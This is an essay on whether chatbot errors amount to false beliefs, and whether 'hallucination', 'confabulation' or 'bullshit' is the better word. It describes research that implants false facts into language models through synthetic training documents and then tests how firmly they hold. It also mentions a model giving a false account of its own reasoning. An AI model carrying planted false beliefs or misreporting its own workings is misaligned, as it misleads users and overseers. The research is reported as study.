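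Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that the question-and-answer format seems to activate by default. Features for unfamiliar names, such as Michael Batkin, strengthen them. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by artificially activating the "known answer" features when the question was about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, in one case chess.

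The same thing can happen without anyone's interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. It had apparently failed to decline before because it recognised Karpathy's name, even though it had no paper of his to name. When asked about Josh Batson, a co-author of theirs who is less famous than Karpathy, the model said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

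The invented title for Kalai's dissertation could have come about in the same way. The models that produced it may have had enough information about Kalai to treat him as familiar, but no record of the title. The cases differ, since the paper in the Karpathy example exists and Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model. But if the same explanation applies, the invented title is a guess that the models failed to suppress, and they need not have stored a false title for his dissertation.

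A false state might still be involved. If the function of the "known answer" features is to indicate that the model has the answer, they were inaccurate about Karpathy, and the model misrepresented its own knowledge. If their function is only to indicate that a name is familiar, they were accurate, and the mistake was that familiarity determined whether the model answered. The labels don't show which function the features have, because researchers chose the labels after looking at when the features were active.

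Finding the invented title inside the model before the model wrote it wouldn't show that the model believed the title was real either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. It seems to have been planning the rhyme, and a plan to write a word isn't a belief. A model could plan to end a title with "Machine Learning" in a similar way.

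The researchers also acknowledge limits to this work. They traced connections in a simplified copy of the network, then checked them by changing activity in the original. They estimate that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they describe are successes. They often had to change the features a great deal to affect the answer. Activating the features for unfamiliar names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan, so they have found only part of the mechanism.

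### Falsehoods that researchers put there

Researchers have learned more about false answers that stay the same by creating them deliberately. Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. Some contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible reports of events, for example that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The researchers tried three methods. They stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, they made targeted changes to the network's weights, or they trained the model further on about 40,000 documents written by another AI system, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true. (They mixed in as many ordinary web pages, because the model otherwise kept bringing up the false fact in answers to unrelated questions.)

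They then measured how deeply the model held the fact, partly by testing whether it relied on the fact in other tasks. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, should also use the higher temperature when it writes software for an oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. The prompt and the documents generally led the model to rely on the fact in this way, but the targeted changes to the weights mostly didn't.

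The researchers also tested whether the false fact survived a challenge. They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer according to common sense. They asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact. They also had a second AI system argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt often gave it up, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other system. Making one such model reason for longer didn't help much. It noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still decided on 450°F.

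The less plausible facts were easier to dislodge, and belief in them could be inconsistent. The model trained on the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but called it a mistake when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether this model had a false belief about gravity. It resembles a student who has learned a formula for one kind of exam question without comparing it with what else she knows.

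The third measure was the truth probe. After models were trained on documents, the probe usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false. Surprisingly, it did the same when the false fact was only in the prompt, although models often abandoned such facts under pressure. So the probe may classify a statement as true when the model is only treating it as true temporarily.

Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They trained it on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then used a probe to look for any pattern that separated the false facts from true statements, including facts on subjects the probe hadn't seen. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The model represented the missed facts so much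 like ordinary knowledge that no simple probe of this kind could tell them apart.

The probe's ability to tell the other facts apart doesn't show that the model disbelieved them. The invented documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. The probe also relied partly on features for hypothetical situations, which might mean that the model treated some of the facts more like suppositions.

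A follow-up study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), looked for a method between prompting and full training. It trained a model on documents that assumed a fact, each preceded by a note stating that fact. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the fact when someone challenged it over several turns. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, without the note, resisted such challenges better.

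The model learned the outdated answer in ordinary training, the same way it learned who the mayor's predecessors were. Nothing in the training text could show that this answer would soon be out of date, so a good truth probe should classify it as true, along with the rest of the model's ordinary knowledge. If these measures are any guide to belief, the outdated answer should do at least as well on them as the most plausible of the implanted facts, although Slocum and colleagues didn't test a case like it. The invented title should do badly, at least if it appears again in a new conversation.

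The robustness measure needs care, however, because a believer should give way to good evidence. A model that kept its answer after reading a newspaper report of the election would score well for robustness but seem less like the woman who has been abroad. A more informative test would be whether the model keeps its answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong but changes it after reading a reliable report.

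### How sure is the model?

A guess might also differ from a belief in how confident the model is, but Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that we can measure a model's confidence. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's objections to three methods of measuring it.

We could ask the model how confident it is, but the system picks its words partly at random, so it might output "80%" once and "60%" the next time. We could also ask the original question many times and count how often the answer is the same, but the result depends on settings outside the network. One of them, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the system favours more likely tokens. If the network gives a token the probability *p*, the chance of picking it at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose two titles differ in their opening word, and the network gives these words probabilities of 60% and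 40%. The system picks the more likely word 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 98% of the time at 0.1, although nothing in the network has changed.

At a temperature of zero, a system always picks the most likely token, so a chatbot that has been inventing a different title on every attempt would normally start repeating one title. It would be strange if changing this setting turned a guess into a belief. Variation between attempts is therefore weaker evidence of guessing than it first appears, and repetition is weaker evidence of belief. Rewording the question, or asking the model to use the title in another task, is a better test.

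The remaining method is to look directly at the probabilities the network computes. These are probabilities of tokens, and Keeling and Street argue that we have no good way to infer from them how confident the model is in what a sentence says. A model might give the former mayor's name a low probability as the first word of its reply only because the reply is likely to begin with "The". Conversely, after the words "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine", the probability of "Learning" is presumably close to 100%, but this shows that the phrase is familiar, not that the model is sure about Kalai's dissertation.

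A truth probe doesn't avoid the problem either. The probability it produces measures how clearly the probe can classify the model's activity, so a probe could give a 99% probability that the model is in serious doubt.

### Believing and going along

Friedman and Duede have a more general objection to looking for beliefs inside a model. People often rely on things they don't believe. Someone planning a picnic may expect a dry day but still book a hall and make all her other plans as if it were going to rain. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this *acceptance*. While she is planning, the assumption that it will rain guides what she does, fits with her other plans and affects many decisions, so it might meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements.

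We can tell acceptance from belief by changing the circumstances. If the hall were free, or if someone offered her a bet on the weather, she might stop assuming that it would rain. Her belief about the weather should depend on the forecast, not on the price of the hall. Friedman and Duede think that current probes are too crude to detect this difference, and that researchers have to observe how a model behaves as the evidence and the stakes change. Slocum and colleagues' results support them, since the probe gave the same reading for facts in a prompt and facts learned from documents, and the difference appeared only under challenge.

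They also worry that researchers will find whatever concepts they look for. For example, researchers who studied a network trained on moves in the board game Othello got very different results when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Similarly, a researcher who trains a probe with the labels "true" and "false" might miss that the model is tracking what experts believe.

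Friedman and Duede base what they see as a better approach on an argument from neuroscience. John Krakauer and colleagues argued that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own, and that we need to see birds fly before we can work out what feathers contribute. The equivalent for a language model is to vary the conversation, the available tools and what the model has already read. Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models for opinions on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and then gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated an issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had often changed.

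This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on a probe alone, but it is less damaging to Millière and Buckner's test, which already checks how the model's output changes. Behaviour alone can show that a model gives consistent answers about the mayor, but it takes internal experiments to show whether one state is responsible for all of them or the model has learned each answer separately.

Friedman and Duede mainly want to predict and control what models do, and they say that researchers can often do so without deciding whether models have mental states. They would describe the results about plastics without mentioning beliefs. To find out whether a model is mistaken about the mayor, we would have to combine the two approaches. Researchers could replace the state that leads the model to name the former mayor, then ask the model to draft a complaint, plan a visit to city hall and bet on who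 will sign the next budget. If only the answer to "Who is the mayor?" changed, the state would look more like a stored reply than a belief.

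## Is "hallucination" the wrong word when nothing is perceived?

Most people who call a chatbot's answer a hallucination haven't run experiments of this kind. They use the word for the invented title, and often for the outdated answer, because both sound right and are false. But psychologists use it for something that happens in perception, and a text-only chatbot doesn't seem to perceive anything. The word may also suggest that the system is mistaken in the way someone with a false belief is, though even people can hallucinate without believing anything false.

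### Seeing what isn't there

Philosophers usually distinguish hallucinations from illusions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) explains. In an illusion, you perceive a real object but it looks different from how it is, as a white wall may look yellow in peculiar lighting. In a hallucination, you have an experience that seems exactly like perceiving an object, but you aren't perceiving one. For example, you might seem to see a snow-covered churchyard when there is no churchyard in front of you.

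Philosophers need only the possibility of such an experience, but psychologists study people who actually hallucinate, and their definitions require a little less. In 2008, the neuroscientists André Aleman and Frank Larøi defined a hallucination as a "conscious sensory experience" that happens without corresponding stimulation of the sense organ (reproduced in Slovaronline's *Aleman and Laroi's Definition of Hallucinations*). It has to seem real enough to resemble a perception, and the person must not feel directly in control of it, so deliberately picturing a churchyard doesn't count.

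Neither definition requires the person to be fooled, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described his grandfather Charles Lullin, an 89-year-old magistrate who had begun to see men, women, birds and buildings after a cataract operation. According to *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, a 2026 review, Lullin knew none of them were real. This is typical of what doctors now call Charles Bonnet syndrome, which affects people who have lost some or all of their sight. The most widely accepted explanation, given in *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, is that the visual part of the brain becomes overactive when it receives too little input and generates images of its own.

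So Lullin hallucinated without having a false belief about the birds, while the woman who spent the year abroad has a false belief about the mayor but hasn't hallucinated. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the philosophy blogger Hilarius Bookbinder quotes the psychologist William James, who made the same distinction. For James, a hallucination is a sensation whose object "happens not to be there", whereas a delusion is "a false opinion about a matter of fact". Even if a chatbot literally hallucinated, then, we would still have to ask whether it believed what it seemed to perceive.

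### From fingerprints to chatbots

Computer scientists first used "hallucination" for something they wanted a system to do. In the doctoral thesis *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) simulated a neural network that could generate patterns like fingerprints. The aim was a network that would settle only into clean patterns, and so turn a smudged print into the corresponding clean one.

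In *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), Baker and Kanade did something similar for photographs. Their program learned what faces usually look like, then used this to sharpen blurred ones. It could combine as few as two or three small images into one with 16 to 64 times as many pixels, and Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated". In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they called their method a "hallucination algorithm" and reported that it did significantly better than existing methods on faces and printed text.

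A program like this may add an eyelash that the person doesn't have, which does little harm in a family photograph. But medical researchers have found networks adding a fracture-like line to an unbroken bone, or a lesion to healthy tissue. Both kinds of program add plausible detail that wasn't in the input. Whether people want that detail depends on how they will use the picture.

By 2008 Yonggang Deng and William Byrne were using "hallucination" for a fault in translation software. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the current usage to later work by Lee and colleagues, who found that small changes to a sentence could make a neural translation system produce something unrelated to it. In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues applied the word to anything in a summary that the original document didn't support, even if it was true.

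Meanwhile, people had begun to apply the word to systems with no source document to be faithful to. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a small language model had hallucinated a link in a citation, an early error similar to the invented title. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, the company described hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true". Newspapers took up this broader sense after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related definition of the word in 2023.

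The early uses of the word were better metaphors than the later ones. A face enhancer, a translator and a summariser all receive an input that their output should match, so an addition with no basis in the input is a little like an experience with no object. A chatbot that answers a question about Adam Kalai from what it learned in training receives no such input, only the question. The word lost most of its connection with perception as engineers extended it to any confident falsehood.

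### Macbeth's dagger

The objection to the word is short:

1. Hallucination is a failure of perception.
2. A model that works only with text doesn't perceive.
3. So such a model doesn't hallucinate.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue for something close to this in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. Their example is Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth is using his eyes in the normal way, and they are almost always reliable because they connect him to the world, but this time something has gone wrong. ChatGPT, by contrast, only ever tries to produce text that sounds human. When it outputs a falsehood, it hasn't failed to represent the world on that occasion, because it never tries to. (They would rather call the output bullshit, because ChatGPT can't care whether it is true.)

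This version makes a stronger claim than the short one, because it denies that ChatGPT represents the world at all. People can represent things they aren't perceiving, as when they think about someone who isn't in the room. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that post-training can give a model the function of producing true statements, then a false answer can be a failed representation. The model still wouldn't have perceived anything, so the objection is safer without the claim about representation.

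Macbeth is also an awkward example for anyone who treats hallucination as a kind of false belief. He can't grasp the dagger, wonders whether it is only "a dagger of the mind", and soon concludes, "There's no such thing." Like Lullin, he goes on hallucinating for a while without being deceived.

Saying that a model perceives its prompt wouldn't justify the word "hallucination." If DeepSeek-V3 misperceived the word "DEEPSEEK" when it counted two or three Ds, that would be an illusion rather than a hallucination, because the word was in the prompt. Perception of the prompt wouldn't explain the invented title either, since the model had no trouble with the user's question and went wrong about something the prompt didn't contain.

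The outdated answer is even less like perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts seeing a churchyard with thinking about it. What you see depends on how the churchyard is now, but in winter you can think about how it looks in spring. The chatbot without web access names the same mayor regardless of who holds the office now, so its answer is more like a thought or a memory, if it is like any mental state.

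Hilarius Bookbinder accepts the objection and concludes that AI systems "don't hallucinate, they suffer delusions". A reader replies that this makes matters worse, because a delusion in James's sense is a false opinion and he or she doesn't think these systems have opinions. The reader is right that "delusion" is no improvement if we want a neutral word, because it would commit us to saying that the chatbot has a false belief about the mayor, and we are still trying to find out whether it does.

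### Does the word do any harm?

Many critics care less about whether the word is accurate than about its effects. In *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’*, published by the United Nations University, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, writes that an AI system "is not perceiving reality in the first place". He thinks the word makes an ordinary engineering failure sound mysterious, encourages people to imagine a flawed, humanlike mind, and lets companies avoid responsibility by seeming to put the blame on the machine. Hicks, Humphries and Slater make similar criticisms.

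These are claims about how people react to a word, and neither article cites a test of them. In the 1960s, some people treated the chatbot ELIZA as if it understood them, long before anyone said that chatbots hallucinate, so fluent replies can have this effect without the word. People also talk about a computer's memory without supposing that it remembers things as they do. They may come to understand "hallucination" in the same way, although the metaphor is newer and we are more likely to take it literally when the machine is talking to us.

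The worry about blame has some basis. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about claiming a bereavement discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The case shows that a company may try to blame its software, but the airline could have made the same argument about an "error" or a "mistake".

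Plainer vocabulary wouldn't guarantee a more accurate picture of these systems either. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to provide roughly a built-in way of saying "I don't know", though Marwala writes that a model has none.

### A kettle that isn't in the picture

Many chatbots now accept photographs and sound, so the second step of the objection isn't obviously true of them. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a kitchen, and the model lists a kettle that isn't there. The model's input was a picture formed by light from a real kitchen, so this error is at least closer to a failure of perception than the invented title is.

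Liu and colleagues describe how researchers have classified such errors. Early work only recorded mismatches, such as an object that wasn't in the picture or one with the wrong colour. HallusionBench, a 2024 test, distinguishes two causes. In a *language hallucination*, what the model learned in training overrides the evidence in the picture. In a *visual illusion*, the part of the system that handles the picture misinterprets it. Savvy-Bench, a 2025 test, combines information from different senses in scenes that change over time, and its results suggest that models have trouble keeping track of a coherent scene.

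The kettle could have either cause. If the model mentions it only because kitchens usually have one, the model is like someone who describes a friend's kitchen after barely glancing at it, and we wouldn't say that this person hallucinated a kettle. If the part of the network that processes the picture represents a kettle on the worktop, the comparison with perception is much better. Researchers could try to tell these cases apart by using Millière and Buckner's test to look for a representation of a kettle in the activity of the visual part. The errors that HallusionBench calls hallucinations may be the ones that least resemble hallucinations.

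Even the better comparison is incomplete, because Aleman and Larøi's definition requires a conscious experience. People may perceive some things unconsciously, but an unconscious hallucination is hard to make sense of when the definition is about how things seem to someone. We could borrow Schwitzgebel's asterisk and say that the model has a *hallucination\**, which is like a hallucination in its causes and effects but may lack the experience. A speech transcription system might have one if it detected a voice in a silent recording. Whether it literally hallucinated would depend on whether it was conscious.

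If the user forgets to attach the photograph and the model describes a kitchen anyway, its error is more like Anton-Babinski syndrome than hallucination, unless the missing photograph somehow sets off activity in the visual part of the network. *Hallucinations in an Elderly Patient with Severe Visual Impairment* contrasts Charles Bonnet syndrome with Anton-Babinski syndrome, in which people who have gone blind after a stroke or head injury deny that they can't see. The brain's speech areas no longer receive anything from the visual areas, but still produce a description. Lullin had images and knew they weren't real, whereas a patient with Anton-Babinski syndrome may have only the description.

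### Perception as controlled hallucination

The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Andy Clark describe ordinary perception as a *controlled hallucination*. In their view, the brain constantly predicts what is causing its sensory signals, and we experience its best predictions. The signals control these predictions by correcting them when they are wrong. In a hallucination in the usual sense, the signals no longer control the predictions.

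A language model also makes predictions, so someone might say that it hallucinates all the time and that its true answers are just the controlled hallucinations. The theory does suggest why systems that predict would fill gaps with plausible detail. Lullin's brain received too little input from his eyes and filled in birds and buildings, much as a model with no record of Kalai's dissertation fills in a likely title.

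But Seth and Clark are explaining perception, so their account still needs a perceiver. The brain's predictions are about the causes of sensory signals and affect experience, whereas a text-only model predicts tokens. No signal from the dissertation arrives to correct the title as the model writes it, whether the title is invented or right, so we can't divide the model's answers into controlled and uncontrolled ones as the theory requires. Web search would provide something more like control, because a page from a library catalogue could correct the title. Even then, the chatbot would be checking a claim, as a person does when looking something up, and looking something up doesn't stop a hallucination.

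### Hallucination as a technical term

It might be better to defend the word by giving up the comparison with perception. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, agrees that AI models don't consciously perceive the world and that the term is misleading, but he suspects that it is too late to replace it. He defines it for scientific uses of generative AI instead. An output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

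- It misrepresents its subject, on the standard interpretation of outputs of that kind.
- Nobody introduced the misrepresentation deliberately to make the subject easier to study, as a physicist does by ignoring friction.
- The model's own generative activity produced the misrepresentation, which didn't come from the training data or from the user's input.

His main example is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some stretches of protein have no stable shape, but the program may still predict a neat, compact fold for them. Chemists interpret its output as the shape of the molecule, so the fold misrepresents the protein. The developers reduced but couldn't eliminate the problem by training the program on extra examples that show these stretches as loose loops.

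AlphaFold 3 also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, and chemists can take a low score as a warning not to rely on a fold. Rathkopf says the fold is still a hallucination after they have recognised it as one. He compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to people who have measured them. As in psychology, a hallucination in his technical sense needn't deceive anyone.

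Rathkopf rejects a rival definition by Aithal and colleagues, who studied small image-generating models. They call an output *x* a hallucination if *q*(*x*) ≤ ε, where *q*(*x*) measures how common things like *x* are in the real data and ε is a small threshold. Rathkopf objects that an output unlike anything in the data might be a discovery. If we extend the definition to text, it might also fail to count the invented title "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" as a hallucination, because the title looks so much like a real one.

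On Rathkopf's definition, the invented title is a hallucination. Readers would normally interpret the reply as giving the real title, nobody introduced the mistake as a useful simplification, and the model apparently made it up. The outdated answer is less clear, but it probably isn't a hallucination in this sense. The model reproduces its training text, which was accurate in the spring, and it gave the same answer when that answer was true, so it is more natural to attribute the error to the election. Someone could still object that the reports were about the spring and that the model turned them into a claim about December.

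Rathkopf's first condition makes error depend on how people interpret outputs. He discusses a website that generates pictures of cats that don't exist. The pictures misrepresent if we take them for photographs, because photographs depict particular animals, but if we know how they were made, we can still learn from them what cats look like. If everyone came to read a chatbot's replies as examples of what a plausible answer might look like, then, strangely, the invented title would stop being a hallucination, although nothing in the model had changed. Dennett's coin detector is a similar case. Rathkopf could accept this result, since he cares about whether scientists draw the right conclusions from an output.

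### False according to which world?

Liu and colleagues propose a broader definition of hallucination in a paper that first appeared in December 2025. In their example, a model has been given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher studying summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one studying general knowledge might say the answer is true.

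Liu and colleagues think each researcher is assuming a different *reference world model*, a specification of what is true for the purposes of the task. It could be a document, a database, the state of a game or the real world. A test must also specify which part of this world is relevant to the question, and which source wins if sources conflict. Every claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in an answer *y* to a question *x*, and *T*(*x*, *c*) is the status of a claim *c*, then:

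*y* is a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one *c* in *C*(*y*)

In one of their examples, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for novels about alienation. Murakami does write such novels, but Jon Fosse won the prize, so the answer contains a hallucination. A claim whose truth is unknown doesn't count as a hallucination, and neither does a hedge such as "this is likely to be the title", unless the hedge is precise enough to be false.

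The definitions classify some of the earlier examples differently:

| Answer | Unsupported by the source document | Rathkopf's conditions | False in the reference world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented title | No document to compare | Yes | Yes, if the reference is the library's records |
| The outdated answer | No document to compare | Probably not | Yes, if the reference is the city in December |
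| The correct title, given against a CV that gets it wrong | Yes | No | Yes, if the CV overrides other sources |
| A stranger's birthday, guessed correctly | No document to compare | No | No |

The drawback of Liu and colleagues' definition is that it counts nearly every false statement as a hallucination. They describe hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that users can observe, and want to separate it from errors a system can make even when its internal model is right. But their formula checks only the claims in the output, so it counts the false press release about poverty in the MASK tests as a hallucination, though the release looks more like a lie. A researcher who claims to have cut hallucinations by 40% should therefore say which kind.

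Neither definition requires the system to have beliefs. Rathkopf relies on the standard interpretation of an output, so derived intentionality is enough. Searle could accept that AlphaFold 3 hallucinates in this sense, because chemists supply the meaning. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye could probably accept it, since they allow that a chatbot's sentence can be false on its most natural interpretation. Liu and colleagues' formula also requires only sentences that someone can check. They also refer to an internal model of the world, which would require something inside the system to misrepresent the world, but that something need not be a belief.

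People can therefore call the invented title a hallucination, in either technical sense, without deciding whether machines have minds, but the label isn't evidence that the chatbot believed the title. If anything, the label in Rathkopf's sense counts against belief, since it probably excludes the outdated answer, which is the better candidate for a false belief.

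## Would "confabulation", "bullshit" or "guess" describe the errors better?

Critics who object that a text-only chatbot doesn't perceive anything usually want to replace "hallucination" with another word. "Confabulation", "bullshit" and "guess" don't suggest perception, but each implies something different about the mind of the person who confabulates, bullshits or guesses. A word might fit the invented title but not the outdated answer, or it might imply a belief that we have no good reason to ascribe to the chatbot.

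### Filling a gap

In 2023 the technology journalist Benj Edwards suggested "confabulation". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote his explanation that someone confabulates when their memory has a gap and the brain fills it convincingly, without intending to deceive. Suppose a man with a damaged memory tells his doctor that he spent yesterday at the office, although he retired years ago. He has made this up but believes it, so he isn't lying.

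The invented title resembles confabulation in some ways. The model apparently has no record of the title of Kalai's dissertation, and it produces a plausible one with no obvious aim to deceive. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, adopted "confabulation" as its term for confident but false output from generative AI.

But people usually believe what they confabulate. Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox describe a typical confabulation as an inaccurate or badly supported story that the speaker believes and may maintain when someone argues against it. If the comparison is exact, the chatbot has a false belief about the title. Yet the title changes from one attempt to the next, so we have less reason to ascribe a belief here than in the case of the outdated answer. The outdated answer, however, isn't a confabulation, because the chatbot isn't filling a gap. It has plenty of information about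 the mayor, but that information is old. Similarly, we wouldn't say that the woman who has been abroad is confabulating when she names the former mayor.

Some people who prefer "confabulation" are not thinking of memory. Stevan Harnad, who described the symbol grounding problem, discusses the term with the chatbot Claude in *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025). He compares chatbots' errors to two syndromes in which patients are not making up for a lost memory. Patients with Capgras syndrome insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and patients with Cotard syndrome may insist that they are dead.

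Harnad accepts that these patients differ greatly from Claude, because they have feelings and he thinks Claude has none. Patients may also defend their stories fiercely. Clive Wearing, a musician with severe amnesia, could become violent when people confronted him with evidence against what he said. Chatbots, by contrast, learn in training to admit a mistake at once, apologise and look for something else that will please the user. Harnad adds that nobody knows the mechanism behind confabulation, so even if the comparison is apt, it doesn't do much to explain why chatbots go wrong.

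Pantsar and Fabry reject "confabulation" as a word for chatbot errors. Researchers apply it to people with dementia, young children, hypnotised adults and healthy volunteers who explain their choices in experiments, so it isn't clear what we would be comparing chatbots to. If we restrict the word to memory, a confabulator is someone who seems to remember an event from their own past that never happened. As far as anyone knows, chatbots have no personal experiences to misremember. Pantsar and Fabry also think people confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and they see no evidence that chatbots do this.

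The point about memory is a good reply to Edwards but not to Harnad. The healthy volunteers also suggest a kind of error that "confabulation" might suit better than it suits either of our cases. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. But when they examined its internal activity, they found that it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model gave a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, apparently without access to the true one. The volunteers do something similar, although we would still have to ask whether the model believed its account.

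### Speech without concern for truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may write whatever sounds knowledgeable, and this is bullshit even if some of it happens to be true. Frankfurt wrote of the bullshitter, "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student is hiding that he is just trying to sound knowledgeable, more than he is hiding any fact about the book.

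Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They think that some of Frankfurt's examples involve no such deception, so they distinguish two forms of bullshit. *Hard bullshit* comes from a speaker who intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and *soft bullshit* from one who is indifferent to the truth but has no such intention.

In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, it intends to produce convincing, humanlike text, since its designers built it to do that. Either way, they conclude, it is indifferent to the truth. They recognise that a rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either, but a rock doesn't produce text that looks like somebody's assertion.

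They are less sure about hard bullshit. In their view, ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech, and this gives readers the impression that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions. If we treat this function as an intention, ChatGPT intends to mislead us about itself.

Pantsar and Fabry object that we may find it useful to describe a system as if it had intentions when it has none. An interpretationist would want more argument, because on that view such a description is true if it is useful enough. Pantsar and Fabry also point out that if the developers are the ones deceiving, we are no longer talking about the chatbot, and say they see no evidence that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to deceive. The claim that ChatGPT's main function is to imitate people is also open to doubt. If post-training can give a model the function of stating facts, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, imitation isn't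 its only function.

### One process for true and false answers

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater write that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". Their view depends on the claims that the same process produces both ChatGPT's true and false answers and that this process is indifferent to truth.

The claim that one process produces both true and false answers is roughly right. The same weights and procedure produce every answer, although some of the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku differs depending on whether it treats a name as familiar. But having one process doesn't make a system indifferent to the truth. A witness relies on the same memory for the parts of a robbery she gets right and the parts she gets wrong, and she may still care a great deal about the truth.

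So the argument depends on the claim about indifference. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. But developers train models to be accurate as well as fluent. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some errors that models learn from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. If the process were sensitive only to how convincing a sentence sounds, we would expect those errors to survive, because many people find them convincing.

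This suggests that the truth, or at least what raters take to be true, has some effect on the output. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a model still doesn't *care* about the truth, however accurate it becomes. They may be right, but if that were enough to make its output bullshit, far too many things would count. A railway station's announcement system uses live data to put together sentences such as "The 9.15 to Leeds is running ten minutes late." These look like somebody's assertions, and the system cares about nothing. But few people would call them bullshit, because they depend on where the trains are.

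If bullshit is instead text that the truth does not influence, training for accuracy can make a model bullshit less, and some models will bullshit more than others. Fisher (2024) argues similarly in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that language models need not bullshit if they have appropriate guardrails, and that a model's tendency to do so depends on its make-up, as a person's does.

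Other critics think "bullshit" credits chatbots with too much. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* calls the label a category error, because Frankfurt was describing agents who can know things and language models aren't agents of that kind. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* similarly argues that only a speaker with beliefs and intentions can be indifferent to truth. This objection has some merit. We might call a juror indifferent to the evidence because she could have taken it seriously, but we wouldn't say this of a kettle, which can't consider evidence.

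Pantsar and Fabry also object that even the definition of soft bullshit mentions the speaker's agenda, and ChatGPT doesn't have one. This objection is less convincing, because the definition requires only that there be no intention to mislead anyone about an agenda, and something without an agenda meets that condition.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argue that if a model misperceived its sources, we could help it by providing better ones. In 2024 they thought that attempts to do this with databases and search engines hadn't worked very well. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, though they agree that it doesn't eliminate them.

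The invented title is a good example of bullshit if the word means text that the truth doesn't influence. The model had enough information to produce a title that suited a computer scientist, but the real title seems to have had no effect on the answer. The case citations that ChatGPT made up for a lawyer's brief in 2023 were probably similar. The outdated answer is a poor example, because if somebody else had been mayor in the spring, the newspapers would have named that person, and so would the model.

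Hicks, Humphries and Slater would call both answers bullshit. They would also say this of the answer the model gave about the mayor in the summer, when it was correct. On their view, "bullshit" describes everything a chatbot outputs, so we would still need another word for its errors.

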